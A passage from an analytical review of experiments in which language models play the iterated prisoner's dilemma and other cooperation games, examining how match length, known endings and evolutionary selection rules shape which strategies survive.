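| Gemini 1.5 Flash (older) | 63% | 47% | Not run |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (older) | 81% | 80% | Not run |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (newer) | 85% | 77% | 2% |
| GPT-4o mini (newer) | 88% | 87% | 96% |

Both Gemini models cooperated less as matches got shorter, while the OpenAI models hardly changed between 10% and 25%. The populations in the fifth and final phase of the runs with the newer pair were:

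| Players | Start | p = 10% | p = 25% | p = 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 2 | **7** | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 2 | 2 | **16** |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Suspicious Tit for Tat | 2 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Prober | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Random and Alternator | 2 each | 0 | 2 each | 0 |
| The other five | 2 each | 2 each | 2 each | 0 |

At a 10% termination probability, the Bayesian strategy grew most, probably because it needs several rounds to identify its opponent's strategy and ten rounds give it time. Gemini 2.5 Flash still defected occasionally, which lowered its scores against Grim Trigger. It cooperated in 70% of rounds in those matches and averaged 21.9 points, when steady cooperation would have earned about 29. With the older pair of models, Win-Stay, Lose-Shift led at the same termination probability, finishing with 6 players to Grim Trigger's 5 and Bayesian's 3.

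At a 25% termination probability, the population did not change with the newer pair of models. With the older pair, one Tit for Tat player replaced one Prober. (According to the paper's text, GPT-3.5 Turbo lost ground in that run, but the population table lists two copies in every phase.) Payne and Alloui-Cros call 25% a "sweet spot" between settings that reward trust and settings that reward exploitation. But their selection rule rounds each group to a whole number of players, so small differences in score can leave the population unchanged. The lack of change is therefore weak evidence that the strategies did equally well.

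The 75% run eliminated every strategy that normally opens by cooperating. Three matches in four ended after a single round, so most of a player's score came from its first move. Gemini 2.5 Flash now defected almost every time, and Suspicious Tit for Tat always defects first. Over the five phases, Gemini went from 2 players to 4, 8, 17 and 16, and Suspicious Tit for Tat went from 2 to 4, 7, 7 and 8. Only these two strategies remained from the fourth phase on.

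These results agree with the thresholds. Cooperation lasted at 10% and 25%, where both Grim Trigger and Tit for Tat can sustain it, and collapsed at 75%, where neither can. No run had a p between 25% and 75%, so the results do not test the thresholds closely. That gap includes the range between a third and a half, where Grim Trigger can sustain cooperation but Tit for Tat cannot.

Payne and Alloui-Cros read the rise in GPT-4o mini's cooperation rate, from 87% to 96%, as the opposite of what shorter matches call for. The rise may come simply from a larger share of first moves, when there is no defection to retaliate against. That share equals the termination probability, so it grows from a quarter of all moves at 25% to three quarters at 75%. A player that always opens by cooperating, and cooperates on five of every six later moves, would reach 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.83 = 96% without becoming any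 more trusting. GPT-4o mini's mistake would then be keeping its usual opening. The larger share of first moves can't explain Gemini's drop to 2%, which requires a different first move.

### Why similar averages led to opposite fates

Over the whole 75% run, Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked fourth, averaging 2.207 points per move, barely above GPT-4o mini's 2.171. The two averages cover different phases, so the estimates below roughly reconstruct the scores in each phase from the population counts. They assume that Gemini always defects, GPT-4o mini opens by cooperating and usually retaliates, and the Bayesian strategy opens by cooperating.

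| Estimated points per move | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Phase 4 | Phase 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.6 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.4 | 2.0 | Extinct | Extinct | Extinct | 2.2 |

These means are close to the published figures, which suggests that the published figures are averages that count each phase equally. Counting each move equally would give Gemini a mean of about 1.5, because it made about 70% of its moves in the last two phases, when only defectors were left and everyone earned about 1 point.

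In the first two phases, Gemini exploited cooperators, including GPT-4o mini, and scored about 50% more than GPT-4o mini did. By the time Gemini's score fell, GPT-4o mini had been eliminated. Gemini's success also eliminated the opponents against which defection had scored well. The two surviving strategies averaged about 1 point per move, whereas a population of cooperators would have averaged 3.

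### What the written rationales show

Payne and Alloui-Cros took a random 10% sample of the models' rationales from all seven tournaments, including one with repeated mutation and one in which most players were language models. They had two models, one from Google and one from Anthropic, label whether each rationale mentioned the length of the match. The two models' labels matched 84% of the time.

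Gemini mentioned the horizon more often than the OpenAI models did. The shares are about 95% and 76% in one table, but 70% and 58% when totalled from a breakdown by setting, and the paper does not explain the difference. The gap is largest in the 75% run, where 146 of 148 sampled Gemini rationales mentioned the horizon, compared with 3 of 10 from GPT-4o mini. The GPT-4o mini sample is very small because the model was eliminated early.

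In the 25% run, Gemini cooperated less often when its rationale mentioned the horizon (62.5% of moves, compared with 81.6% when it did not), while the OpenAI model cooperated slightly more often (81.8% compared with 78.4%). In one rationale from the 75% run, GPT-4o mini wrote that the match had a 75% chance of ending after any round, but it still cooperated, reasoning that this could build trust if play continued.

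Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models' reasoning produces their decisions rather than justifying them afterwards. Their best example is the only sampled case where Gemini mentioned the horizon at a 75% termination probability and still cooperated. It had miscalculated the expected length as four rounds instead of 1.33. Four rounds would be correct at 25%, where Gemini usually did cooperate, so its move was consistent with its miscalculation. This is suggestive, but it is one case, and an existing inclination to cooperate could have caused both the error and the move. Changing the number in the reasoning text to see whether the move changes would separate the two explanations, but the study includes no such test.

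Gemini also discussed the opponent's likely behaviour less often at a 75% termination probability, in 44 of 147 sampled rationales compared with 57 of 70 at 25%. Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret this as a strategic choice to ignore an opponent the model will hardly meet again. But three quarters of the moves at 75% were first moves, when the opponent had not done anything yet.

### Newer models and the termination probability

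Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, tested five models with p set to 1%, 10%, 20% or 50%. For each value of p, they asked each model 50 times for its first move, and 50 times for its move after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The models did not play out matches. Their answers give a strategy with a one-round memory, which the researchers could analyse mathematically. The table shows how many of the 50 answers were cooperative at 1%, 10%, 20% and 50%, in that order.

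| Model | First move | After exploiting the partner | After mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50, 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49, 45, 30, 10 | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 24, 32, 10, 6 |
| GPT-4o | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 17, 17, 30, 13 |
| GPT-5 | 50, 50, 50, 49 | 43, 42, 39, 9 | 50, 49, 50, 32 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 0, 0 |

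All five models nearly always cooperated after mutual cooperation, and none ever cooperated after being exploited. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 became less cooperative, as expected, when a match was more likely to end. Gemini became less likely to open by cooperating, while GPT-5 still opened by cooperating but became less likely to restore cooperation after a defection.

Gemini reacted early to the rising termination probability, p. At p = 20%, it defected in the first round in 20 of 50 answers, although both Grim Trigger and Tit for Tat can sustain cooperation there. Llama 3.3 70B did not adjust to p but still did well in theory, because it played Grim Trigger, which is a best reply to itself at every value tested, though only just at p = 50%.

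Claude Sonnet 4 also ignored p, but its strategy, called Forgiver, is not a best reply to itself in any match that can end. Forgiver cooperates except in the round after being exploited. An opponent who always defects earns 5, then 1, then 5 again, which averages 3 in an endless match, the same as cooperation. If the match can end, the opponent is more likely to collect each 5 than the 1 that follows it, so defecting earns more. Always defecting earns an expected 31.1 points at p = 10%, compared with 30 for cooperating, and 7.3 compared with 6 at p = 50%.

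Despite that weakness, Claude's strategy won 12 of the 15 round robins that Pal and colleagues ran with the five inferred strategies, when each strategy also played a copy of itself. Four of the round robins used different values of p, and most of the others used different payoffs. The other four strategies rarely defected without provocation, so there was no always-defector to exploit Forgiver.

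Older models responded even less to the size of the termination probability. Pal and colleagues report that GPT-4, in experiments by Akata and colleagues, defected in every round once the prompt mentioned a termination probability, however small. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, describe an earlier experiment in which two copies of GPT-3.5 cooperated at high rates whatever the chance of continuing. Simple learning algorithms in a later version of the GPT-3.5 study did adjust to the chance of continuing, as people do.

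### Known and unknown endings

The thresholds apply only if players do not know which round is last. If they do know, defecting in that round is better whatever the opponent does, because no one can retaliate. Both players can foresee this, so cooperating in the round before cannot secure future cooperation, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument, called backward induction, predicts mutual defection throughout a match of 10 or 1,000 rounds, as long as both players know the length and expect each other to reason this way.

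Pal and colleagues tested this by having their five models play real matches under two prompts, one stating that the match would last ten rounds and the other that it would last at least ten. Under the "at least ten" prompt, every model cooperated in every round. Under the ten-round prompt, GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game and in no earlier round, while the other four models always cooperated. GPT-5 therefore took the 2-point gain available in the last round but did not extend the reasoning to earlier rounds. The other models did not take that gain, although it requires no assumption about how the opponent reasons.

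Affonso found a wider range of behaviour among newer models in matches with a known length of ten rounds. His figures pool several cooperation games, including the prisoner's dilemma.

| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Under 2.7% | Under 2.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro stayed above 54% through round 9 and then never cooperated in round 10, so the known ending clearly changed its behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6's 57% is harder to interpret. Affonso compares it with the 10–20% that people typically reach in a final round, and sees cooperation as a goal in itself for this model. But Claude played only against fixed strategies, some of which defect often, and it cooperated after just 4.5% of its opponents' defections. Much of its decline by round 10 may therefore be ordinary retaliation,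 which would make its response to the ending even weaker than it appears. Each of these newest models also played only one trial per game and opponent.

What players know about when a match will end matters more than the ending rule in the code. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models that could message each other played matches of exactly 15 rounds. The prompt gave the round number but not the match length. Cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% through round 15. An early version of the paper compared this with the backward-induction prediction, but the second version withdraws the comparison because players who do not know the last round cannot reason back from it.

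The 240-strategy tournament by Singh and colleagues used both kinds of ending, 50 announced rounds and a 5% chance of ending after each round. The paper doesn't report results for the two separately, so it doesn't show whether the models did better under one of them. Even separate results would be hard to interpret, because matches with a 5% chance of ending last 20 rounds on average, and a difference could come from match length as easily as from uncertainty about when the match ends.

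### How people respond to the same settings

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) copied the design of a 2005 experiment by the economist Pedro Dal Bó. In that experiment, some people played matches of one, two or four rounds, and others played matches with the same average lengths but a continuation probability of 0, 0.5 or 0.75. Six models played under both sets of rules, with payoffs of T = 100, R = 65, P = 35 and S = 10. The last two columns below split the model average into the two Claude models and the other four (GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1).

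| Cooperation rate | People | All six models | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 | Other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round, fixed | 10% | 16% | 31% | 9% |
| One round, stated as a 0% chance of continuing | 9% | 33% | 81% | 9% |
| Two rounds, fixed | 10% | 21% | 31% | 16% |
| 50% chance of continuing | 27% | 38% | 83% | 20% |
| Four rounds, fixed | 21% | 24% | 36% | 18% |
| 75% chance of continuing | 38% | 38% | 82% | 14% |

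People cooperated more when the ending was uncertain, by about 17 percentage points at both of the longer lengths, and their cooperation increased further when the chance of continuing rose from 50% to 75%. The six models together also cooperated more with uncertain endings, but the two Claude models account for nearly all of the difference. The other four cooperated about as much whether or not the ending was uncertain, which casts doubt on Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that the models share the human response in an exaggerated form.

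The Claude models were not responding to the prospect of future rounds, either. Claude 3.5 cooperated in 100% of cases when the match was described as having a 0% chance of continuing, but in only 37.5% when it was described as a single fixed round, although the two games are the same. Zheng and colleagues suspect that wording about continuation is enough to prompt cooperation. The samples are small, though. The one-round percentages are all multiples of 1/32, which suggests 32 decisions per model.

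Anwar and Georgalos call the continuation probability the strongest influence on human cooperation in repeated games, and Pal and colleagues cite a 2018 survey by Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette for the same general effect. Anwar and Georgalos also list the regularity that people cooperate more when cooperation is risk-dominant, not just possible in theory. Here, risk-dominant means that Grim Trigger does better than always defect against an opponent who is equally likely to play either one. This requires the share of cooperators needed in the earlier formula to be below one half. With the usual payoffs, that happens when p is below 40%, which is stricter than the 50% limit at which Grim Trigger can just sustain cooperation.

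Even below that limit, people do not always cooperate. In the experiment by Anwar and Georgalos, participants played against GPT-5.2 with payoffs of T = 37, R = 30, P = 17 and S = 0, and each match had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The required share of cooperators is only 27% under these conditions, and the model cooperated in the first round of at least 90% of matches, but participants cooperated in only 49% of rounds. When they could exchange messages with the model before each match, the rate rose to 84%, with the same payoffs and chance of ending.

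## Does the rule that turns scores into survivors change who survives?

A selection rule uses the scores from one stage of a tournament to set the population for the next. For the strategies that ChatGPT-4o wrote for the 2025 study by Willis and colleagues, different rules turn the same scores into different survivors. The aggressive strategies finish last in a round robin, and they die out under the replicator equation even when two thirds of the players start with them. Under the Moran process, they take over a 12-player population more than half the time from that same start.

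### The scores

Willis and colleagues tried three prompts. The default prompt explained the game and asked for a strategy with a given attitude. The refine prompt then had the model criticise its strategy and rewrite it. The prose prompt described a real-world situation with the same structure, such as a trade negotiation, and brought in the game only after the model had made a plan. For each model and prompt, the 75 strategies (25 per attitude) met in 20 all-play-all tournaments with 1,000 rounds to a match. Without noise, ChatGPT-4o's default strategies earned these points per round:

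| Opponent | Points for an aggressive strategy | Points for a cooperative strategy | Points for a neutral strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1.81 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| Cooperative | 2.09 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| Neutral | 2.26 | 2.99 | 2.99 |

The cooperative and neutral strategies are almost interchangeable. Both usually open by cooperating and then play much like Tit for Tat, and they cooperate with each other in at least 99% of rounds. Grouping them as "the others" reduces the table to four numbers. An aggressor earns 1.81 against another aggressor and 2.175 on average against the others. The others earn 1.55 against an aggressor and about 2.99 against each other.

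### Ranking by average score

In a round robin of all 75 strategies, these payoffs give the cooperative strategies an average of 2.51 points, the neutral ones 2.50 and the aggressive ones 2.06. Aggressive strategies outscore their opponents head to head, but both sides score far below 2.99. Willis and colleagues also entered the three attitudes in a tournament with 11 standard programs written by people and repeated it 200 times. The aggressive entries from both ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did poorly there too.

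A ranking doesn't show how a strategy's score changes as the strategy spreads. A common strategy mostly meets itself, so its score against its own copies matters more. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019) relates how often strategies take over in the Moran process to how far their play departs from extortion, the exploitative kind of zero-determinant strategy. Its results agree with earlier proofs that zero-determinant strategies score poorly against themselves and so are not evolutionarily stable.

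### The replicator equation

Knight, Palmer-Liyu and Hutton (2026), in *Discrete Event Population Updates*, write the replicator equation for a strategy s with population share x as

dxₛ/dt = xₛ(fₛ − φ)

where fₛ is the strategy's average score in the current population and φ is the average over all players. With only two types, it simplifies. If x is the share of aggressors, f their score and g the score of the others, then

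dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f − g)

The share of aggressors therefore grows exactly when they outscore the others. In a very large population, a player meets aggressors with probability x, so

f = 1.81x + 2.175(1 − x)

g = 1.55x + 2.99(1 − x)

f − g = 1.075x − 0.815

Aggressors score the same as the others when their share of the population, x, is 0.758. Below that share they die out, and above it they take over the whole population. If they start at a third of the population, they earn 2.05 points to the others' 2.51 and die out quickly. At two thirds the scores are 1.93 and 2.03, so they die out more slowly.

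The tipping point exists because aggression earns 1.81 against an aggressor, while not being aggressive earns 1.55. A population made up almost entirely of aggressors is therefore stable, despite its low payoffs. The starting shares that lead to a given end state form its basin of attraction, and here the aggressive basin covers every starting share of aggressors above 76%. A large basin can matter more than high payoffs. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts*, study partners who agree on a sequence of moves and restart it whenever their moves differ. Populations in their model favour sequences with a long opening run of mutual defection over better-paying ones with a short run, because the longer ones have larger basins.

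Chance plays no part in the equation. A population with 75% aggressors always loses them, and one with 77% never does.

### The Moran process

Willis and colleagues ran the Moran process with 12 players. At each step, the computer picks a player to copy based on fitness, which is the player's total score against the other 11. In the paper's example run, all 12 had the same attitude after 29 steps.

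Suppose i of the 12 players are aggressors. Nobody plays against itself, so an aggressor meets i − 1 aggressors and 12 − i others, while one of the others meets i aggressors and 11 − i others. Their average scores per round are

fᵢ = [1.81(i − 1) + 2.175(12 − i)] / 11

gᵢ = [1.55i + 2.99(11 − i)] / 11

The number of aggressors rises by one if the computer copies an aggressor and replaces one of the others, and falls by one if it copies one of the others and replaces an aggressor. With four aggressors, the probability of a rise is 19.7% and the probability of a fall is 23.5%. In the remaining 56.8% of steps the number stays the same. The probability of a fall divided by the probability of a rise is always rᵢ = gᵢ/fᵢ, because the other factors cancel.

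These ratios are enough to find the chance that the aggressors eventually take over. Let hᵢ be that chance with i aggressors. It is an average of the chances one step up and one step down, weighted by how likely each step is, so

hᵢ₊₁ − hᵢ = rᵢ(hᵢ − hᵢ₋₁)

With no aggressors the chance is 0, and with all N players aggressive it is 1. Adding up the differences gives the fixation formula for a start with k aggressors:

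hₖ = (1 + r₁ + r₁r₂ + … + r₁r₂⋯rₖ₋₁) / (1 + r₁ + r₁r₂ + … + r₁r₂⋯r_N₋₁)

If scores make no difference, every r is 1 and the formula gives the neutral baseline, k/N. With the ChatGPT-4o payoffs, the denominator is 28.95, and the numerator is 6.05 for four aggressors and 17.61 for eight. The aggressors' chances are therefore 21% and 61%, compared with baselines of 33% and 67%.

Willis and colleagues ran the process 100 times from each start and observed 14% and 66%. The standard errors are about 4 and 5 percentage points, respectively, so both results are compatible with the formula. The second figure is also slightly uncertain because the three percentages published for that start add up to 102%, which 100 runs cannot produce.

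The formula also fits the study's other model and prompts. The table gives the scores with cooperative and neutral strategies merged, and the aggressors' chances when they start as four of 12.

| Model and prompt | Aggressor v. aggressor | Aggressor v. others | Others v. aggressor | Others v. others | Replicator tipping point | Formula | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, default | 1.81 | 2.18 | 1.55 | 2.99 | 76% | 21% | 14% |
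| ChatGPT-4o, refine | 2.20 | 2.60 | 2.54 | 2.98 | None | 19% | 19% |
| ChatGPT-4o, prose | 1.65 | 2.32 | 2.10 | 2.88 | None | 12% | 13% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, default | 1.56 | 1.43 | 1.44 | 2.98 | 93% | 5% | 4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refine | 1.87 | 2.11 | 2.06 | 2.68 | None | 16% | 16% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prose | 1.64 | 2.22 | 2.01 | 2.64 | None | 15% | 14% |

"None" means that aggressors shrink from any starting share under the replicator equation. The formula works about as well for the four newer models that Zúñiga Bolívar tested with 500 runs each. For their default prompts, it predicts 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (he observed 2%), 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash (2%), 13% for Gemini 3.1 Pro (14%) and 1% for GPT-5.4 Mini (2%). He reports no separate payoffs for the neutral strategies, so these predictions use the cooperative payoffs for both. Among the ten cases, the formula clearly misses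 only the ChatGPT-4o default result, and that looks like chance in a small sample.

A good fit also means that the payoff table already contains nearly all the information in these Moran runs. Further runs add little except sampling error, which can mislead. In ChatGPT-4o's default runs that started with four of each attitude, 53 ended all cooperative and 33 all neutral. The two attitudes' payoffs differ by 0.01 at most, so we would expect an even split, and chance would produce a gap this wide about 4% of the time. Zúñiga Bolívar puts the sampling error at about 2.2 percentage points for his 500 runs. For 100 runs it can reach 5.

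The choice of rule can also reverse a comparison between prompts. Zúñiga Bolívar's index divides the average payoff of aggressive strategies by that of cooperative ones, with equal weight on the three kinds of opponent, which is close to a round-robin comparison. For ChatGPT-4o the index is 0.82 with the default prompt and 0.87 with the refine prompt, so the refined aggressors look closer to parity. But by the formula, their chance of taking over from eight of 12 is lower, at 49% against 61%. The refined aggressors earn more than the default ones against every kind of opponent, but they earn less than the others do even when facing an aggressor (2.20 against 2.54). Willis and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT-4o with refinement carries a significant risk of ending in aggression, especially from an aggressive majority. Runs that started with eight aggressors did end in aggression 49% of the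 time, but this is well below the 67% expected from chance alone.

### Why a small population behaves differently

When eight of the 12 players start as aggressors, the replicator equation eliminates the aggressors every time, but under the Moran process they win 61% of the time. Part of the difference comes from the rule that no player plays itself. Each aggressor faces seven aggressors, while each of the other players faces eight and so meets more of the opponents it does badly against. At this starting mix, the two types score exactly the same, 1.94 points a round. The tipping point in a 12-player population is therefore 67% aggressors, not 76%, and the study's aggressive-majority start is at that point.

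Chance explains the rest. At the tipping point, the population is equally likely to gain or lose an aggressor, and whichever group grows then has a small advantage. But the aggressors need to gain only four members to take over, whereas they must lose eight to disappear, and a random walk usually finishes at the end it starts nearer. Willis and colleagues inferred from the 66% that aggressors have neither an advantage nor a disadvantage at this mix. That is correct for the first step, but the others have the advantage at most other mixes, which is why the formula gives 61% and not 67%.

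With the same payoffs and the same starting shares, the formula gives very different answers for larger populations:

| Population | Aggressors take over from one third | Aggressors take over from two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 21% | 61% |
| 120 | Under 1% | About 27% |
| 1,200 | Practically 0% | About 1% |
| Replicator equation | 0% | 0% |

In a larger population, a small difference in score affects many more steps, and a lucky run of copies changes the shares less. Knight, Palmer-Liyu and Hutton note that the Moran process approaches the replicator equation as the population grows. *Fixation probabilities for the Moran process with three or more strategies* (2018) proves a related result for three strategies. If one of them is the strictly best reply to itself, as ChatGPT-4o's default aggressors are, then a large enough population that starts close to everyone playing that strategy almost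 certainly ends with everyone playing it. Results from 12 players are therefore a poor guide to how the same strategies would do in a population of hundreds, where they could do better or worse.

### Copying by comparison

In the Fermi rule, one player compares its score with that of another player picked at random, and may then copy it. Player i copies player j with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(πⱼ − πᵢ)))

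where π is a player's score and β is the selection strength. If β is zero, the player copies half the time whatever the scores are. If β is very large, it copies whenever the other player scored more and almost never otherwise.

With four aggressors among 12 players, the aggressors average 2.08 points a round and the others 2.47. At β = 1, an aggressor that compares itself with one of the others copies it 60% of the time, while one of the others that compares itself with an aggressor copies it 40% of the time. The fixation formula still applies, with rᵢ = e^(β(gᵢ − fᵢ)) in place of gᵢ/fᵢ.

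The Moran process can also include a selection strength, ε, which controls how much scores affect fitness. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (Foster, Knight and Krapohl, 2026) defines fitness as 1 − ε + επ, where π is the score and ε runs from 0 (scores are ignored) to 1 (fitness equals the score, as in the 2025 study). The next table applies each rule to the same ChatGPT-4o payoffs.

| Rule | Aggressors take over from 4 of 12 | From 8 of 12 |
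|---|---|---|
| No selection | 33% | 67% |
| Moran process, ε = 0.1 | 30% | 65% |
| Fermi rule, β = 0.25 | 25% | 63% |
| Moran process, ε = 1 | 21% | 61% |
| Fermi rule, β = 1 | 11% | 56% |
| Fermi rule, β = 4 | 1% | 50% |
| Replicator equation | 0% | 0% |

The Moran process and the Fermi rule always agree about which type has the advantage, since both favour whichever scores more in the current mix, but they differ in how strongly they favour it. When aggressors start as four of 12, their chance of taking over falls from 33% to 1% as selection gets stronger. When they start as eight of 12, it falls only to 50%, because the two types start with equal scores and whichever gains a member first then has the advantage and takes over.

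The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect on the Fermi rule as multiplying β by ten. Scaling the payoffs this way does not change the unscaled Moran process, because the ratios of the scores stay the same.

Foster and colleagues class both rules as outward-looking because players copy others who are doing well. They prove that such rules limit cooperation in games where defectors outscore cooperators, and that rules under which players examine their own alternatives can allow more. Under one of these, introspection dynamics, a player compares its score with what it would have earned by playing differently. The paper's examples are public goods games, but the distinction also matters for the ChatGPT-4o payoffs. In a group with eight aggressors, everyone averages 1.94, so nobody has a reason to imitate anyone else. An aggressor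 that switched would face the same 11 opponents and earn 2.07, while a non-aggressor that became aggressive would drop to 1.91. Introspective players in this group would therefore tend to move away from aggression, while imitators would drift either way.

### Squaring and rounding

Payne and Alloui-Cros used a rule of their own, which has four parts:

1. Divide each strategy's average score per move by the mean over all strategies present. The mean counts each strategy once, however many copies it has.
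2. Square the result and multiply it by the strategy's number of copies.
3. Round to the nearest whole number.
4. If the total is above 24, remove players one at a time from the lowest-scoring strategy that still has any. If it is below 24, add copies of the highest-scoring strategy.

Squaring makes selection stronger, as Payne and Alloui-Cros intended, but rounding works against it in small groups. A strategy with two copies gets a third only if 2 × (relative score)² reaches 2.5, which requires a score of at least 112% of the mean. It loses a copy only if its score falls below 87%. The band within which nothing happens depends on the number of copies:

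| Copies | Loses a copy below | Gains a copy above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% of the mean | 122% of the mean |
| 2 | 87% | 112% |
| 4 | 94% | 106% |
| 8 | 97% | 103% |
| 16 | 98% | 102% |

Copy counts are rounded to whole numbers, and fractions do not carry over to the next phase. A strategy with two copies that beat the mean by 10% in every phase would be rounded from 2.42 back to 2 each time. Without rounding, it would have more than four copies after four updates. A strategy with 16 copies would gain two from a 5% lead in a single phase. The rule therefore makes it harder for a small group to start growing than for a large one to keep growing.

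Nearly all the runs started with two copies of each of 12 strategies, so the 87–112% band applied to every strategy at first. The band probably explains why no group changed size in one run at a 25% termination probability. All 12 strategies had to stay within it through all four updates, since any change to one group would have forced a change in another. The best strategy could still have outscored the worst by up to 29% in every phase. Without rounding, a gap that large would have left almost eight copies of the best for each copy of the worst. The real differences were probably smaller. Over the whole run, Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked fourth with 2.718 points per move and GPT-4o mini ranked eighth with 2.657. Without rounding, even this 2% gap would have given Gemini about 20% more copies than GPT-4o mini.

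Payne and Alloui-Cros measure instability by the average distance between successive population counts, and report a U-shape with its low point at a 25% termination probability. The two 25% runs score 0 and 0.354, the latter because one player moved from one strategy to another once in four updates. At 10%, the same band applied and several strategies scored outside it, so scores were probably closer together at 25%. Closer scores are a weaker finding than a balance between cooperation and exploitation.

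Trimming, the fourth part of the rule, can also eliminate strategies that scored fairly well. At a 75% termination probability, Random, Alternator, Bayesian and Grim Trigger each had two copies in the third phase and Win-Stay, Lose-Shift had one, but all five were gone by the fourth. Rounding alone removes a two-copy strategy only if it scores less than half the mean, and these five cannot all have scored that low. The relative scores of the seven remaining strategies had to add up to 7. Gemini's rise from eight players to 17 implies a relative score of about 1.46, and Suspicious Tit for Tat must have scored less than Gemini, or trimming would not have held it at seven players. The other five therefore averaged at least 81% of the mean.

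The lower-scoring groups disappeared because the two largest groups both scored above a mean that isn't weighted by group size. The rounded counts then added up to more than 24, and the rule emptied the lower-scoring groups one after another to make room. The defectors would probably have won this run under any of the other rules too, but more slowly.

The trimming seems to have changed how a language model fared in another tournament. Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, the Bayesian strategy and Random started with four copies each, with a 10% termination probability. By the third phase, Random had one copy, Claude had four, and the others had five each. In the next phase, GPT-4o mini fell to three, Claude rose to five, Gemini and Bayesian rose to six each, and Random disappeared.

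These counts could have arisen without GPT-4o mini playing noticeably worse than the others. Suppose that Random scored 60% of the mean and the other four about 110% each. Rounding then gives Claude five players and the other three six each, a total of 23 for 20 places. The rule removes all three surplus players from whichever of the four scored lowest, even if it trailed by a hundredth of a point. Payne and Alloui-Cros say GPT-4o mini lost ground because it was too trusting of more ruthless opponents. It was probably the lowest scorer of the four, but its fall from five copies to three may be a poor measure of how far behind it was.

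### Selection strength in larger populations

In a 2026 study, Willis and colleagues directly tested the effect of selection strength, using the Fermi rule and three group games rather than the prisoner's dilemma. In the public goods game, players can contribute to a pot that grows and is shared equally. In the collective risk game, everyone benefits only if at least half the group contributes. In the common pool game, players harvest a resource that regrows but is destroyed if too many of them harvest heavily. Players see only how many others cooperated in the last round.

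Each of 512 simulated users has one of six types, which combine a model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) with an attitude (collective or selfish). In every generation, each user plays four games in groups of four or 64, then compares its score with that of one other user and may copy that user's type. A small mutation rate keeps all six types present, and the study reports their average shares over the last 100 of 2,000 generations, in 100 runs. Scores run from 0 to 1. At β = 1, the main setting, a user scoring 0 copies a user scoring 1 in 73% of comparisons. The figure is 56% at β = 0.25 and 98% at β = 4.

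The table shows the share of users with the collective attitude, with welfare in brackets. Welfare runs from 0%, the lowest total payoff a group could get, to 100%, the highest.

| Game and group size | β = 0.25 | β = 1 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, 4 | 53% (71%) | 40% (65%) | 18% (49%) |
| Collective risk, 4 | 26% (67%) | 18% (57%) | 24% (56%) |
| Common pool, 4 | 61% (83%) | 56% (91%) | 12% (94%) |
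| Public goods, 64 | 23% (19%) | 11% (4%) | 4% (1%) |
| Collective risk, 64 | 24% (26%) | 9% (23%) | 3% (24%) |
| Common pool, 64 | 36% (24%) | 19% (15%) | 6% (8%) |

In groups of 64, selfish users form the majority at every selection strength (β), and stronger selection enlarges that majority. Willis and colleagues' conclusion that larger groups carry more risk of poor outcomes holds at all three values of β. In groups of four, which attitude wins can depend on β. In the common pool game, the collective attitude has a majority at β = 0.25 and β = 1, but only 12% of users at β = 4.

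Welfare in that game still rises from 83% to 94% as the collective attitude disappears. At β = 4, 87% of users have selfish strategies written by Gemini, which harvest with enough restraint in small groups to keep the resource from running out. Stronger selection favored a model whose selfish strategies happen to be restrained, so the share of each attitude is a poor measure of the population's welfare. Raising the number of games per generation from four to 16, which makes scores less dependent on lucky groupings, hardly changed any of the results at β = 1.

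Selection at β = 1 is weak in each comparison. With prisoner's dilemma scores of 0 to 5 rescaled to the same 0-to-1 range, it would equal β = 0.2 in points per round, which is close to no selection in the 12-player table. The populations here still become lopsided, with up to 80% of users on a single type, because 512 users each make a comparison in each of 2,000 generations and chance has little influence in a population that large.

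Zúñiga Bolívar points out an apparent conflict between these selfish outcomes and the cooperative ones he found with 12 players, and asks whether the selection rule or population size explains it. The rule is an unlikely cause, at least on its own, because the Moran process and the Fermi rule favour the same type in any given mix. A larger population would also have hurt the aggressors in the ChatGPT-4o example. A more basic difference is that a player in the prisoner's dilemma can answer a defector directly, while players in the 2026 games cannot tell who defected and can only punish the whole group. The group-size results also suggest that the game itself matters, since moving from groups of four to groups of 64 cut the collective share in the public goods game from 40% to 11% with the rule, the population and the models unchanged.

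## How much does the starting population decide?

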